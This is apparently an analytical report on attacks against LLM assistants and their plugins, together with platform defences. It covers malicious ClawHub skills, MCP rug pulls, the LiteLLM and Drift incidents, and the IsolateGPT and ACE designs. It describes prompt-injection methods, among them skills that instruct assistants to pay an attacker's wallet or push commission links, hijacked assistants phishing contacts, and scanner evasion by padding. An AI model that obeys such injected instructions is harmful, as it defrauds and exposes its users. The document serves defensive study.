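Attackers can keep their access to a user's own computer through the platform's plugin configuration or the operating system's lists of programs to run at set times. Unit 42 found that some malicious skills for the OpenClaw assistant posed as automatic updaters and added a scheduled job that kept contacting the attacker's server even after the user had removed the skill. The malware in the LiteLLM attack of March 2026 also left files for a background service and, on some systems, unauthorised programs in the cluster of servers where it ran, according to BeyondMachines' *Supply Chain Attack Targets LiteLLM Library to Steal Cloud Credentials*.

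Saved memories can do the same thing without any program. If ChatGPT saves a sentence from the travel plugin as a fact about the user, the platform may give it to the model months later, in a conversation about something else, even if she has since uninstalled the plugin. Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed how an attacker could stay in ChatGPT after the first attack and keep copying every conversation. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports seven flaws and techniques in ChatGPT, including persistence. Some of them could expose private information from a user's memories.

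A scheduled agent gives an attacker more than a memory does. A memory has no effect until the user starts a conversation, but Zenity's agent ran 12 times an hour whether or not she opened ChatGPT. It also ran on OpenAI's servers, so antivirus software on her laptop would not have stopped it, nor would reinstalling the operating system.

### Phishing with a trusted assistant

An assistant with access to someone's accounts can write as that person, and people are less suspicious of a colleague than of an unexpected email with a link. Zenity's agent sent a Teams message from the victim's account asking people to confirm their login for a new sign-in system. A link in the message led to a fake Microsoft page that collected passwords. The researchers also tested a request to approve a transfer of $242,500 and a calendar invitation that quietly included the attacker.

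In another demonstration, Zenity Labs took over ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, with a single comment planted on the social network X. The browser's assistant then sent phishing messages to the victim's WhatsApp contacts and used her card to place an Amazon order for the researchers.

The user is also a target. Suppose the attacker wants her airline password. The assistant has the details of her Friday flight to Lisbon, so it could tell her that the airline needs her to sign in again to keep her seat, and give her a link. Unlike a phishing message, the request would appear in a window she opened, as part of an answer to her own question. The flight details would also be correct.

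### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, made by Salesloft. Businesses connected it to services such as Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens for many companies.

SecurityWeek reports that, according to Salesloft, the intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March through June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon, without going through the chatbot, and took the tokens. From August 8 until at least August 18, they used the tokens to copy data out of Drift customers' Salesforce accounts.

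Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, concluded that the intruder mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting large amounts of data, the intruder searched it for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and access tokens for the data company Snowflake. The data included support cases, where customers sometimes paste credentials when asking for technical help. The intruder later deleted the export jobs, but the logs survived.

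Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20. Eight days later, Google found that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email integration on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised every Drift customer to treat any token connected to Drift as compromised.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The Hacker News also reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected. The figure of 22 is a minimum because it counts only companies that confirmed it. Larsen and colleagues describe stolen records but give no sum of money.

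The evidence shows only that the attacker stole credentials and used them. Google's security company Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance inside the Salesloft and Drift applications, so nothing indicates that the chatbot gave anyone a false answer. The case is still relevant to LLM platforms because the stolen Drift tokens gave access to the customer records of hundreds of companies, and the intruder could use the tokens without sending the chatbot a message.

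### Attacks on Langflow and LiteLLM

Criminals have also attacked software closer to the model. Their ransomware attacks have used at least one of the older Langflow flaws listed in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Another older flaw, CVE-2025-3248, let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run Python code on it without logging in. Attackers used it in 2025 to install Flodrix, malware that makes a server help flood other sites with traffic.

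These intruders came in over the network, not through a plugin. They had enough access to control the orchestration layer, but ransomware and traffic floods do not need that control. Those attacks use the server's files and network connection, so they would work as well on a server that had nothing to do with AI. The catalogue records that attackers have used a flaw, but not how many servers they reached or what the owners lost.

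The attack on LiteLLM, a widely used model gateway, was better targeted. On March 24, 2026, someone published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. LiteLLM checked its code before each release with a security scanner called Trivy, which attackers had compromised. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they probably used Trivy to steal the credentials for publishing new versions. They then uploaded their packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) attributed the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

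Both versions carried malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. The code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, administrators' server login keys, and the program's environment variables, where operators often keep the keys for their model providers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* put LiteLLM's downloads at 95 million in the preceding month, or about 85,000 every 40 minutes at an even pace. The number of victims must be smaller, perhaps much smaller, because many installations are pinned to an older version and automated systems download the same package repeatedly. LiteLLM's hosted service and official container image were not affected. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* reports that its team and the security company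 Veria Labs found no sign of tampering in the 20 most recent earlier versions.

Some people may have received the malware through a plugin. LiteLLM warned that other software, such as MCP servers, could have installed the bad version automatically. If an honest developer had built a travel plugin on LiteLLM without pinning the version, a user who installed the plugin locally that morning could have had the keys on her laptop stolen. Reviewing the plugin's own code would not have revealed the malware, because it was in a package the plugin depended on.

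Code inside the gateway could also have rewritten the model's answers, but LiteLLM's analysis describes only a credential stealer. Stealing keys was arguably the better choice for a group with less than an hour, because a stolen key works until its owner replaces it, even after the malicious package is gone.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers used plugins to attack OpenClaw users. These plugins, called skills, sometimes include code, and users install them from a marketplace called ClawHub.

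In early February 2026, the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. In the same period, Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. Of the 341 skills Koi found, 335 presented Atomic Stealer as a program they needed in order to work. Atomic Stealer is malware that criminals can rent from its makers to steal passwords and other sensitive data from Apple computers. Trend Micro found the same kind of skill on other sites, and the code of some remained in ClawHub's public repository after the marketplace had removed their listings.

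The instructions could deceive either a person or the assistant. A cautious user might wonder why a tool for summarising videos needs her to paste a command into a terminal, but her assistant may run the command without question if the instructions describe it as a required step.

ClawHub responded by scanning skills for malware. Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. In one, the attacker put the harmful instruction at the top of a text file and followed it with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip files that large. Two others delivered password stealers, using nearly the same false requirement as the February skills but a new server. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them.

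All these figures are counts of skills. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many people installed them, and how much those people lost is unknown. A skill that installed Atomic Stealer gave the attacker enough control of the machine to alter the assistant's settings and answers. Attackers mostly used this control to steal passwords and, in one group of skills, the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

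The other two of Unit 42's five skills contained no password stealer and made money from the assistant's behaviour. One, letssendit, instructed assistants to pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet as part of a joint launch of a new token. The operator could buy the token first, at the lowest price, and sell it once the assistants had made it look popular.

The other skill, money-radar, was used to steer models for profit. It offered advice on banks, brokers and money transfers to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Whenever a user asked a financial question, the skill instructed the assistant to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and always use the links provided, which earned the publisher a commission. The user saw these as recommendations from her own assistant. The publisher could change the list, and so the advice, at any time without altering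 the skill that ClawHub had scanned.

Commission links are legal in many places, and a biased recommendation does less harm than a false bank account number, but the same method could deliver either. Attackers have also altered models' answers outright, as the operators of the nine code-injecting gateways did. For Money-radar to work, a user only had to install it and ask where to keep her savings. It did not require control of a gateway, a machine or an account.

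## Defences for the platform and for its users

Checking a plugin before publication is not enough, because its behaviour can change after a marketplace has scanned it, as money-radar showed. A platform can also interrupt an attack when the plugin starts, when the user connects an account, when the model calls a tool, or after an intruder has got in. A defence at one of these points usually does little against attacks at the others.

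### Before installation

A plugin directory can review code, descriptions and requested permissions before it lists a plugin. Reviewers are likely to catch crude attacks, such as a skill that presents a password stealer as required software. But the quality of review varies, and nine of 11 directories published OX Security's sample plugin with its hidden command.

A digital signature on a plugin package shows who released it and whether anyone has changed it since, so it would expose a copy that a stranger had altered on a download site. But a dishonest publisher can sign malware, and so can an attacker who steals the publisher's key. For a remote plugin, like the flight search in the running example, the code that answers requests stays on the developer's server, where the developer can change it at any time.

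The NSA describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs that exploited this freedom. A malicious MCP server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a poisoned one after its second use. The new description made the assistant hand over messages from a legitimate WhatsApp plugin. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) calls such a delayed attack a "rug pull" and points out that a directory's review covers only what a plugin contains on the day of submission, so the host has to catch later changes.

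A host can pin a server's description by recording a fingerprint of the version the user approved and asking for approval again if it changes. Pinning would have caught the WhatsApp attack, but it would not catch a server that changed its behaviour and kept its description, or an instruction hidden in a hotel review.

A plugin from an honest developer can still be unsafe if nobody maintains it. The NSA warns that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, so flaws that researchers find in them may go unfixed. It advises organisations to choose supported projects and to give new plugins their strictest code review.

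### When a plugin starts

A platform that starts local plugins can refuse to run any command that isn't on an approved list. The Flowise bypass showed that the list has to specify complete commands, so it suits a company with a few known plugins better than a hobbyist who tries new ones every week. Such a list would have protected the open settings pages that OX found, but it would not have stopped the attack on mcp-remote, where the harmful command arrived later from the server.

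A sandbox limits what a plugin can do once it is running. The NSA recommends using operating system controls, such as AppContainers on Windows and seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux on Linux, to deny each plugin access to files and networks it does not need. A sandbox around mcp-remote could have kept the attacker away from the user's documents. It could not have blocked mcp-remote from launching programs altogether, because mcp-remote has to open a browser for the user to sign in.

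The NSA also advises organisations to run plugins that handle private data locally, which keeps the data off an outside developer's server. This is safe only if the plugins run in the sandbox, because an unconfined local plugin has the user's own permissions. A proxy that lets plugins contact only approved addresses would block most attempts to send stolen files to a stranger, but a hostile travel company could still collect them at its own approved address.

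None of these controls affects what the model reads. A perfectly confined travel plugin can still supply a poisoned description.

### When the user connects an account

A stolen token does less damage if it grants few permissions and expires soon. If the mailbox token permits reading but not sending, a thief cannot use it to write to the user's colleagues. A one-hour expiry limits how long the thief can use it at all. The NSA criticised MCP for leaving permissions and expiry largely to developers. In the November 2025 version it examined, authorization was optional, and the specification recommended, but did not require, that tokens expire and be replaced.

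MCP requires clients to specify which server a token is for, which, according to WorkOS, prevents a malicious server from obtaining a token meant for another. The requirement was not new in July 2026, since WorkOS dates it to November 2025 and *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* dates it to mid-2025.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes the July revision's six changes to authorization as applications of established OAuth practice. The change most relevant to attackers addresses what Hyrax (2026) calls a mix-up attack. A platform with many plugins deals with many sign-in services, and a hostile one might trick the platform into handing over a code that an honest one issued. Before exchanging a code for a token, the platform must now check that the issuer named in the response is the one it expected. According to Model Context Protocol, however, sign-in services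 only "should" include this name, and the platform has nothing to compare if they leave it out.

Three other changes also reduce confusion:

- The platform must keep the credentials it uses with one sign-in service separate from those for another, and register again if a plugin changes services.
- A platform that registers itself automatically must specify whether it is a website or a program on the user's device, so that the service can check the redirect address properly.
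- The specification gives clearer instructions for finding the sign-in service that belongs to a plugin.

The remaining two changes help with long tasks. A platform that needs more permissions partway through a task should also request the ones it asked for earlier. The specification explains how to request a refresh token, which a platform can exchange for new access tokens without sending the user back to the sign-in page. Both changes make it harder to keep access narrow and short-lived, because permissions accumulate during the task and someone who steals a refresh token may keep getting in after the first access token expires.

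Better rules also help only the plugins that follow them. Hyrax cites a survey by Astrix Security in which only 8.5% of MCP servers used OAuth. Even a flawless login does not stop an attacker who misleads an assistant that already has permission. In the AgentForger attack, for example, every connection the agent used was genuine.

Companies can have an administrator make some decisions about connectors instead of leaving them to individual employees. Anthropic lets an administrator approve a connector once and give selected groups access through the company's own login system. It is also testing "tunnels" that connect Claude to MCP servers inside a private network without exposing them to the internet, so scanners that search for open plugins would not be able to reach them. Central approval makes a mistake more harmful, because one bad decision connects everyone in the group.

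### On each call

The NSA recommends checking every tool call against the expected format, range and purpose, and treating every result as untrusted input to the next step. Such checks would stop a file request that reached outside the travel folder. They are much weaker against a plausible lie, because an attacker's email address can have the same format as any other. The detectors that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested performed close to chance on false claims of permission. The NSA describes proxies that inspect MCP traffic as limited and still maturing.

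It also proposes adding signatures, expiry times and protection against repeated messages to MCP traffic. These would help detect messages altered or resent in transit between host and plugin. They would not stop a hostile plugin, which would sign its own poisoned messages. Signing model responses is a separate problem that needs the model provider's cooperation.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits outgoing connections, which is meant to keep stolen data from leaving even if an injected instruction succeeds. This is a sensible defence because a rule in ordinary code does not depend on the model's judgement. However, the limits have to cover every outgoing channel, and Check Point found one that OpenAI had missed. They also do not protect a user whose assistant gives her a false bank account number.

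### How IsolateGPT separates plugins

After their 2023 study of ChatGPT plugins, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner worked with others on *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), a design that stops plugins from sharing one model and one conversation. IsolateGPT, earlier named SecGPT, runs each plugin in a separate "spoke" with its own model instance, memory and operating-system process. Spokes can exchange messages only through a trusted hub.

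The hub and each spoke have an operator, which is ordinary code that passes messages according to fixed rules. Since the operator is not a language model, injected text cannot make it break those rules. The hub also has a planner, which is a language model, and a memory of the user's conversations across all plugins.

Suppose the user asks her assistant to email the Lisbon itinerary to a colleague:

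1. The hub's planner chooses the mailbox plugin for the task and notes that the file store may have to help.
2. The hub starts the mailbox spoke and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and the facts it needs.
3. The mailbox spoke's model works out that it needs a file. Its operator asks the hub for that function, without learning which plugin provides it.
4. The hub returns a temporary identifier and the format that the request and reply must follow. It compares the request with its original plan and warns the user if it did not expect it.
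5. If she agrees, the file-store spoke fetches the itinerary, and the hub asks her again before it passes the reply to the mailbox spoke.
6. The mailbox spoke asks for approval before it sends the email.

A format check can confirm that a reply is a date or a number, but not whether a paragraph contains an instruction, so users have to screen free text themselves. IsolateGPT lets them approve some exchanges for a session or permanently, but it does not allow permanent approval for actions they cannot undo, such as sending email or buying something.

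The operating system enforces the separation. Each process can make only certain system calls and use a limited amount of memory and processor time, and a plugin can contact only its own internet domain.

### What isolation achieved and what it cost

Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with VanillaGPT, an assistant they built with the same features but no isolation. Both used GPT-4. Of the 1,598 attacks they tested, 1,054 came from an existing benchmark, InjecAgent, and they added the other 544 to cover theft from the assistant's own memory.

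Against VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission prompt, each with a warning. Wu and colleagues assumed that users would refuse. Even if users had approved every prompt, at most 7.6% of the attacks could have succeeded, so the separation helped regardless of what users chose. The results do not show how often the same warning would appear when no attack was under way, and users would soon ignore a warning that appeared constantly.

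In a separate demonstration, a malicious taxi app included an instruction for the model to add $10 to a competitor's fare. VanillaGPT followed it. In IsolateGPT, the instruction affected only that app's own spoke, and the user saw both real fares.

The two assistants answered equally well on tasks involving plugins, but the isolated one was slower. With one plugin, isolation raised the average task time from 32.0 to 39.2 seconds. With several plugins, the average rose from 30.3 to 65.3 seconds, mostly because every spoke made its own plan. About three-quarters of all requests took less than 30% longer. In a sample of the requests, using the model cost 1.85 times as much.

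Wu and colleagues started every spoke afresh, so their timings include a delay that a working product could avoid by keeping spokes running. But they also granted all permissions automatically, so the timings leave out the seconds a person would spend reading prompts.

### The attacks on IsolateGPT

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, found three ways to attack IsolateGPT, all of them through the hub. They too used a pair of taxi apps:

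- The dishonest app's description told the hub's planner to leave out its competitor, and the user saw only one fare.
- The app returned a claim that all fare apps were compromised. The hub stopped before it had called the honest app, and reported a technical problem.
- The app returned instructions for its own model to repeat word for word. The hub's model read the repeated text and reported an inflated fare for the competitor.

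The last attack did what the $10 trick in the original study had failed to do. The separate processes worked as intended, but a model in the hub still had to read plugins' descriptions and combine their answers, and anything it read could mislead it. Wu and colleagues had assumed that someone would vet the descriptions before an app store published them. These were demonstrations on a research system, and Li and colleagues do not give success rates.

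### How ACE plans before it reads

ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, keeps plugin text away from the models that matter. It works in three phases.

The first model receives the user's request but no information about which plugins she has installed, so their descriptions cannot influence it. It writes a short program that uses imaginary tools, such as one that loads a document and another that summarises it.

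In the second phase, another model matches each imaginary tool to an installed plugin. It considers one pair at a time, so a plugin cannot argue against its competitors. If several plugins fit, ACE prefers the combination that needs the fewest privileges. It then checks where the program would send the user's data. Each piece of data has a label, such as "financial" or "personal", and each plugin has clearance for certain labels. If L(x) is the set of labels on a piece of data x, and L(f) the clearance of plugin f, then f may receive x₁ to xₙ only if

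L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ) ⊆ L(f)

A plugin must have clearance for every label on everything it receives. If the program would pass bank details to an email plugin that has clearance only for personal data, ACE rejects that combination before any plugin runs. The check also covers indirect leaks, such as a program that writes "0" or "1" depending on the first character of a secret. It misses a leak if the user forgets to label her data correctly.

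In the last phase, ordinary code runs the program, with each plugin in its own container. ACE treats a plugin's answer as a number or text to store and pass on. No planning model reads the answer, so an instruction inside it can't change the plan.

ACE blocked all 1,054 InjecAgent attacks with every model Li and colleagues used, as well as the three attacks that had worked on IsolateGPT. The perfect InjecAgent score follows almost directly from the design, because the benchmark tests whether injected text can trigger an extra tool, and ACE fixes its list of tools before any such text arrives. A plugin can still return a false fare for its own service, which ACE will display.

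ACE's design also made it less useful. In its best configuration, with GPT-4o writing the program and o3-mini matching the plugins, ACE completed 75.2% of the tasks. With GPT-4o in both roles, it completed 47.2%. One request that failed was "Find my future flight." The program called for a tool that searches for flights on sale, but the installed plugin looked up existing reservations, so ACE found no match and stopped. An ordinary assistant would have read the plugin's description and understood the request. Li and colleagues did not run an ordinary assistant on the same tasks, so it is unclear what share of the failures the design caused. They also give no running times, and ACE handles only single requests, not continuing conversations.

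### Why a flaw in the hub defeats isolation

The hub needs access to more information than any plugin. It stores the memory of every conversation, selects which plugin runs, carries the messages and shows the permission prompts. The spokes treat the hub's messages as genuine, so an attacker who controls the hub does not have to break into them. The attacker could forge a request from the mailbox to the file store, answer the permission prompt on the user's behalf, and change the result before the user saw it.

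ACE's design addresses hubs that a plugin can mislead through text, but not ordinary bugs in the hub's code. Wu and colleagues assume that the system running IsolateGPT is uncompromised, and Li and colleagues exclude attacks in which a plugin escapes from its container. Separating the plugins would not have prevented two such bugs in real platforms. Langflow gave strangers administrator rights over its orchestration layer, and ChatGPT's main page contained a library that acted on messages from a sandboxed frame.

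Isolation is still worth having, since it leaves less code to trust. A small hub that follows fixed rules is easier to inspect than a platform where all plugins share the same space. But the hub should get the strictest review, because every other protection depends on it.

### Whether approval prompts work

A confirmation prompt is the last defence against many attacks, and Zapier's confirmation step was enough to stop Rehberger's. But a prompt works only if the user sees it, it shows what will really happen, and she can tell a harmful request from a normal one.

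The first two assumptions often fail. AgentForger switched off Outlook's approvals, and most of the Codex sessions that reached Liu and colleagues' decoys were already running without approvals. OX also warned that users may approve configuration changes blindly.

The evidence on the third assumption is also discouraging. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) cites user studies by Song and colleagues in which people had widespread difficulty identifying malicious MCP servers. Those studies tested how people choose plugins, and judging a single action may be easier. A user who asked for a flight search can see that something is wrong when the assistant tries to email her passport. She is less likely to notice a poisoned description, which most platforms never show her, or one wrong digit in an account number.

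Frequent prompts make all this worse. Wu and colleagues introduced session and permanent permissions because they expected constant questions to tire people. The trade-off is hard to avoid, since an attacker may later take control of an app that has permanent permission. Wu and colleagues' rule for irreversible actions is a reasonable compromise because it saves the user's attention for the few moments when a mistake would do the most harm. This holds only if the prompt names the exact recipient, file or sum, and is drawn by code that neither the plugin nor the model can influence.

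### After a breach

Investigators first need to know what the attacker did, but the NSA found that many MCP implementations keep minimal logs or none. It recommends recording each tool call with its exact parameters, the identity behind it and, where feasible, a fingerprint of the result. After the Drift theft, companies could use the surviving logs to work out what the attackers had taken from their Salesforce accounts.

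The next task is to cut off access. Revoking Drift's tokens stopped the thief from using them, but the stolen records also contained keys and passwords, which each customer had to find and replace. The NSA notes that MCP did not specify how to revoke tokens, so a user who removes a mailbox plugin should not assume that its token has stopped working. She should also withdraw the plugin's access in her mail provider's settings.

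A user whose laptop is infected has to remove the malware before changing passwords, because malware that is still running can steal the new ones too. Changing passwords also doesn't remove anything the attacker planted in the platform, so the user has to check for unfamiliar plugins, scheduled agents, saved memories and changes to the assistant's standing instructions.

Organisations can shorten this work by following the NSA's advice to keep a list of every plugin with its version and known flaws, and to scan their networks regularly for unapproved MCP servers. Such a list would have helped with the OpenCode flaw, which scanners miss because it has no CVE identifier. A company with the list could have checked its version against news reports of the flaw.

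### Gaps in the available tools

Many companies and researchers now offer security tools for MCP. Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared 13 of them with a list of 49 attacks. They assigned each attack to the part of the system that could stop it earliest, then judged whether each tool was in a position to detect, block or limit it. For each part, the table gives the highest share of attacks that any one tool covered and the number of tools that covered none.

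| Part of the system | Best coverage by one tool | Tools with no coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin directories and supply chain | 100% | 4 of 13 |
| Plugin servers | 50% | 3 of 13 |
| Network connections | 50% | 10 of 13 |
| Model | 44% | 5 of 13 |
| Host | 38% | 3 of 13 |
| Client software | 36% | 5 of 13 |

The researchers conclude that most tools focus on places where plugins are easy to inspect, and few protect the host or the network, where a failure can affect far more people. Only two of the 13 tools covered the mcp-remote flaw. None covered attacks that redirect the steps of a task, which is the problem ACE was built to solve.

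These are judgements about what a tool could do, and nobody ran the attacks. The study's figures are also inconsistent in places. Its text lists one tool as protecting network connections, but its summary table lists three, and the percentages do not always match the attack-by-attack grid. The broad pattern is more reliable than any single number. Many of the products watch the same place, so a company cannot assume that using several of them covers everything.

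### Who should make each repair

Protocol, platform and plugin makers have each argued that someone else should deal with these attacks. They are most convincing when they describe what they themselves cannot see or control.

| Party | Repairs it can make | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol designers | Safer defaults in developer kits, clearer login rules, standard ways to verify messages | Software that ignores the rules |
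| Platform operators | Separation of plugins, sandboxes, approval prompts, a secure chat window, safe storage of tokens | Code on a plugin developer's server |
| Model developers | Training models to resist injected instructions | Attacks that never involve the model |
| Plugin developers | Checks on callers, safe handling of input, requests for fewer permissions | Hostile text from other plugins |
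| Users and their employers | Choice of plugins, fewer connected accounts, prompt updates, withdrawal of access | Flaws that they cannot see |

In the dispute over local plugins, OX argued that the protocol's designers should be responsible for security because one change to a developer kit can protect thousands of applications. The objection is that developers can ignore a specification. The NSA quotes the admission in MCP's own documentation that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles".

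Plugin developers have many weaknesses to fix. Kumar and colleagues ran automated code analysis on 222 open-source MCP servers written in Python and found at least one known type of weakness in 191 of them (86%). This is twice the share in the ToFu study, which counted only faults that showed up when the tools ran, so many of the weaknesses may be hard to exploit. Still, only the developer of a remote plugin can add a missing check on who calls it, and a dishonest developer will not do so.

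Users can reduce their risk a good deal by disconnecting plugins they no longer need. A travel plugin, for example, cannot reach a mailbox that the assistant has no access to. But users cannot inspect a remote server or read the descriptions that their platform hides, and the evidence suggests that they would often misjudge what they saw even if they could. An employer with a security team is better placed to assess plugins, which is a reason to let administrators approve them for everyone else.

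Platform operators have the weakest excuse for leaving the problem to others, because the host is what Rostamzadeh and colleagues call the "final programmable control point" before a tool runs. Only the host sees the user's request, the text from every plugin and the action that the model proposes, so only the host can notice when a user asks for a flight search and the model proposes emailing a passport. The host cannot repair the travel company's server, but it decides how much damage that server can do through choices such as putting the travel plugin and the mailbox in the same conversation.
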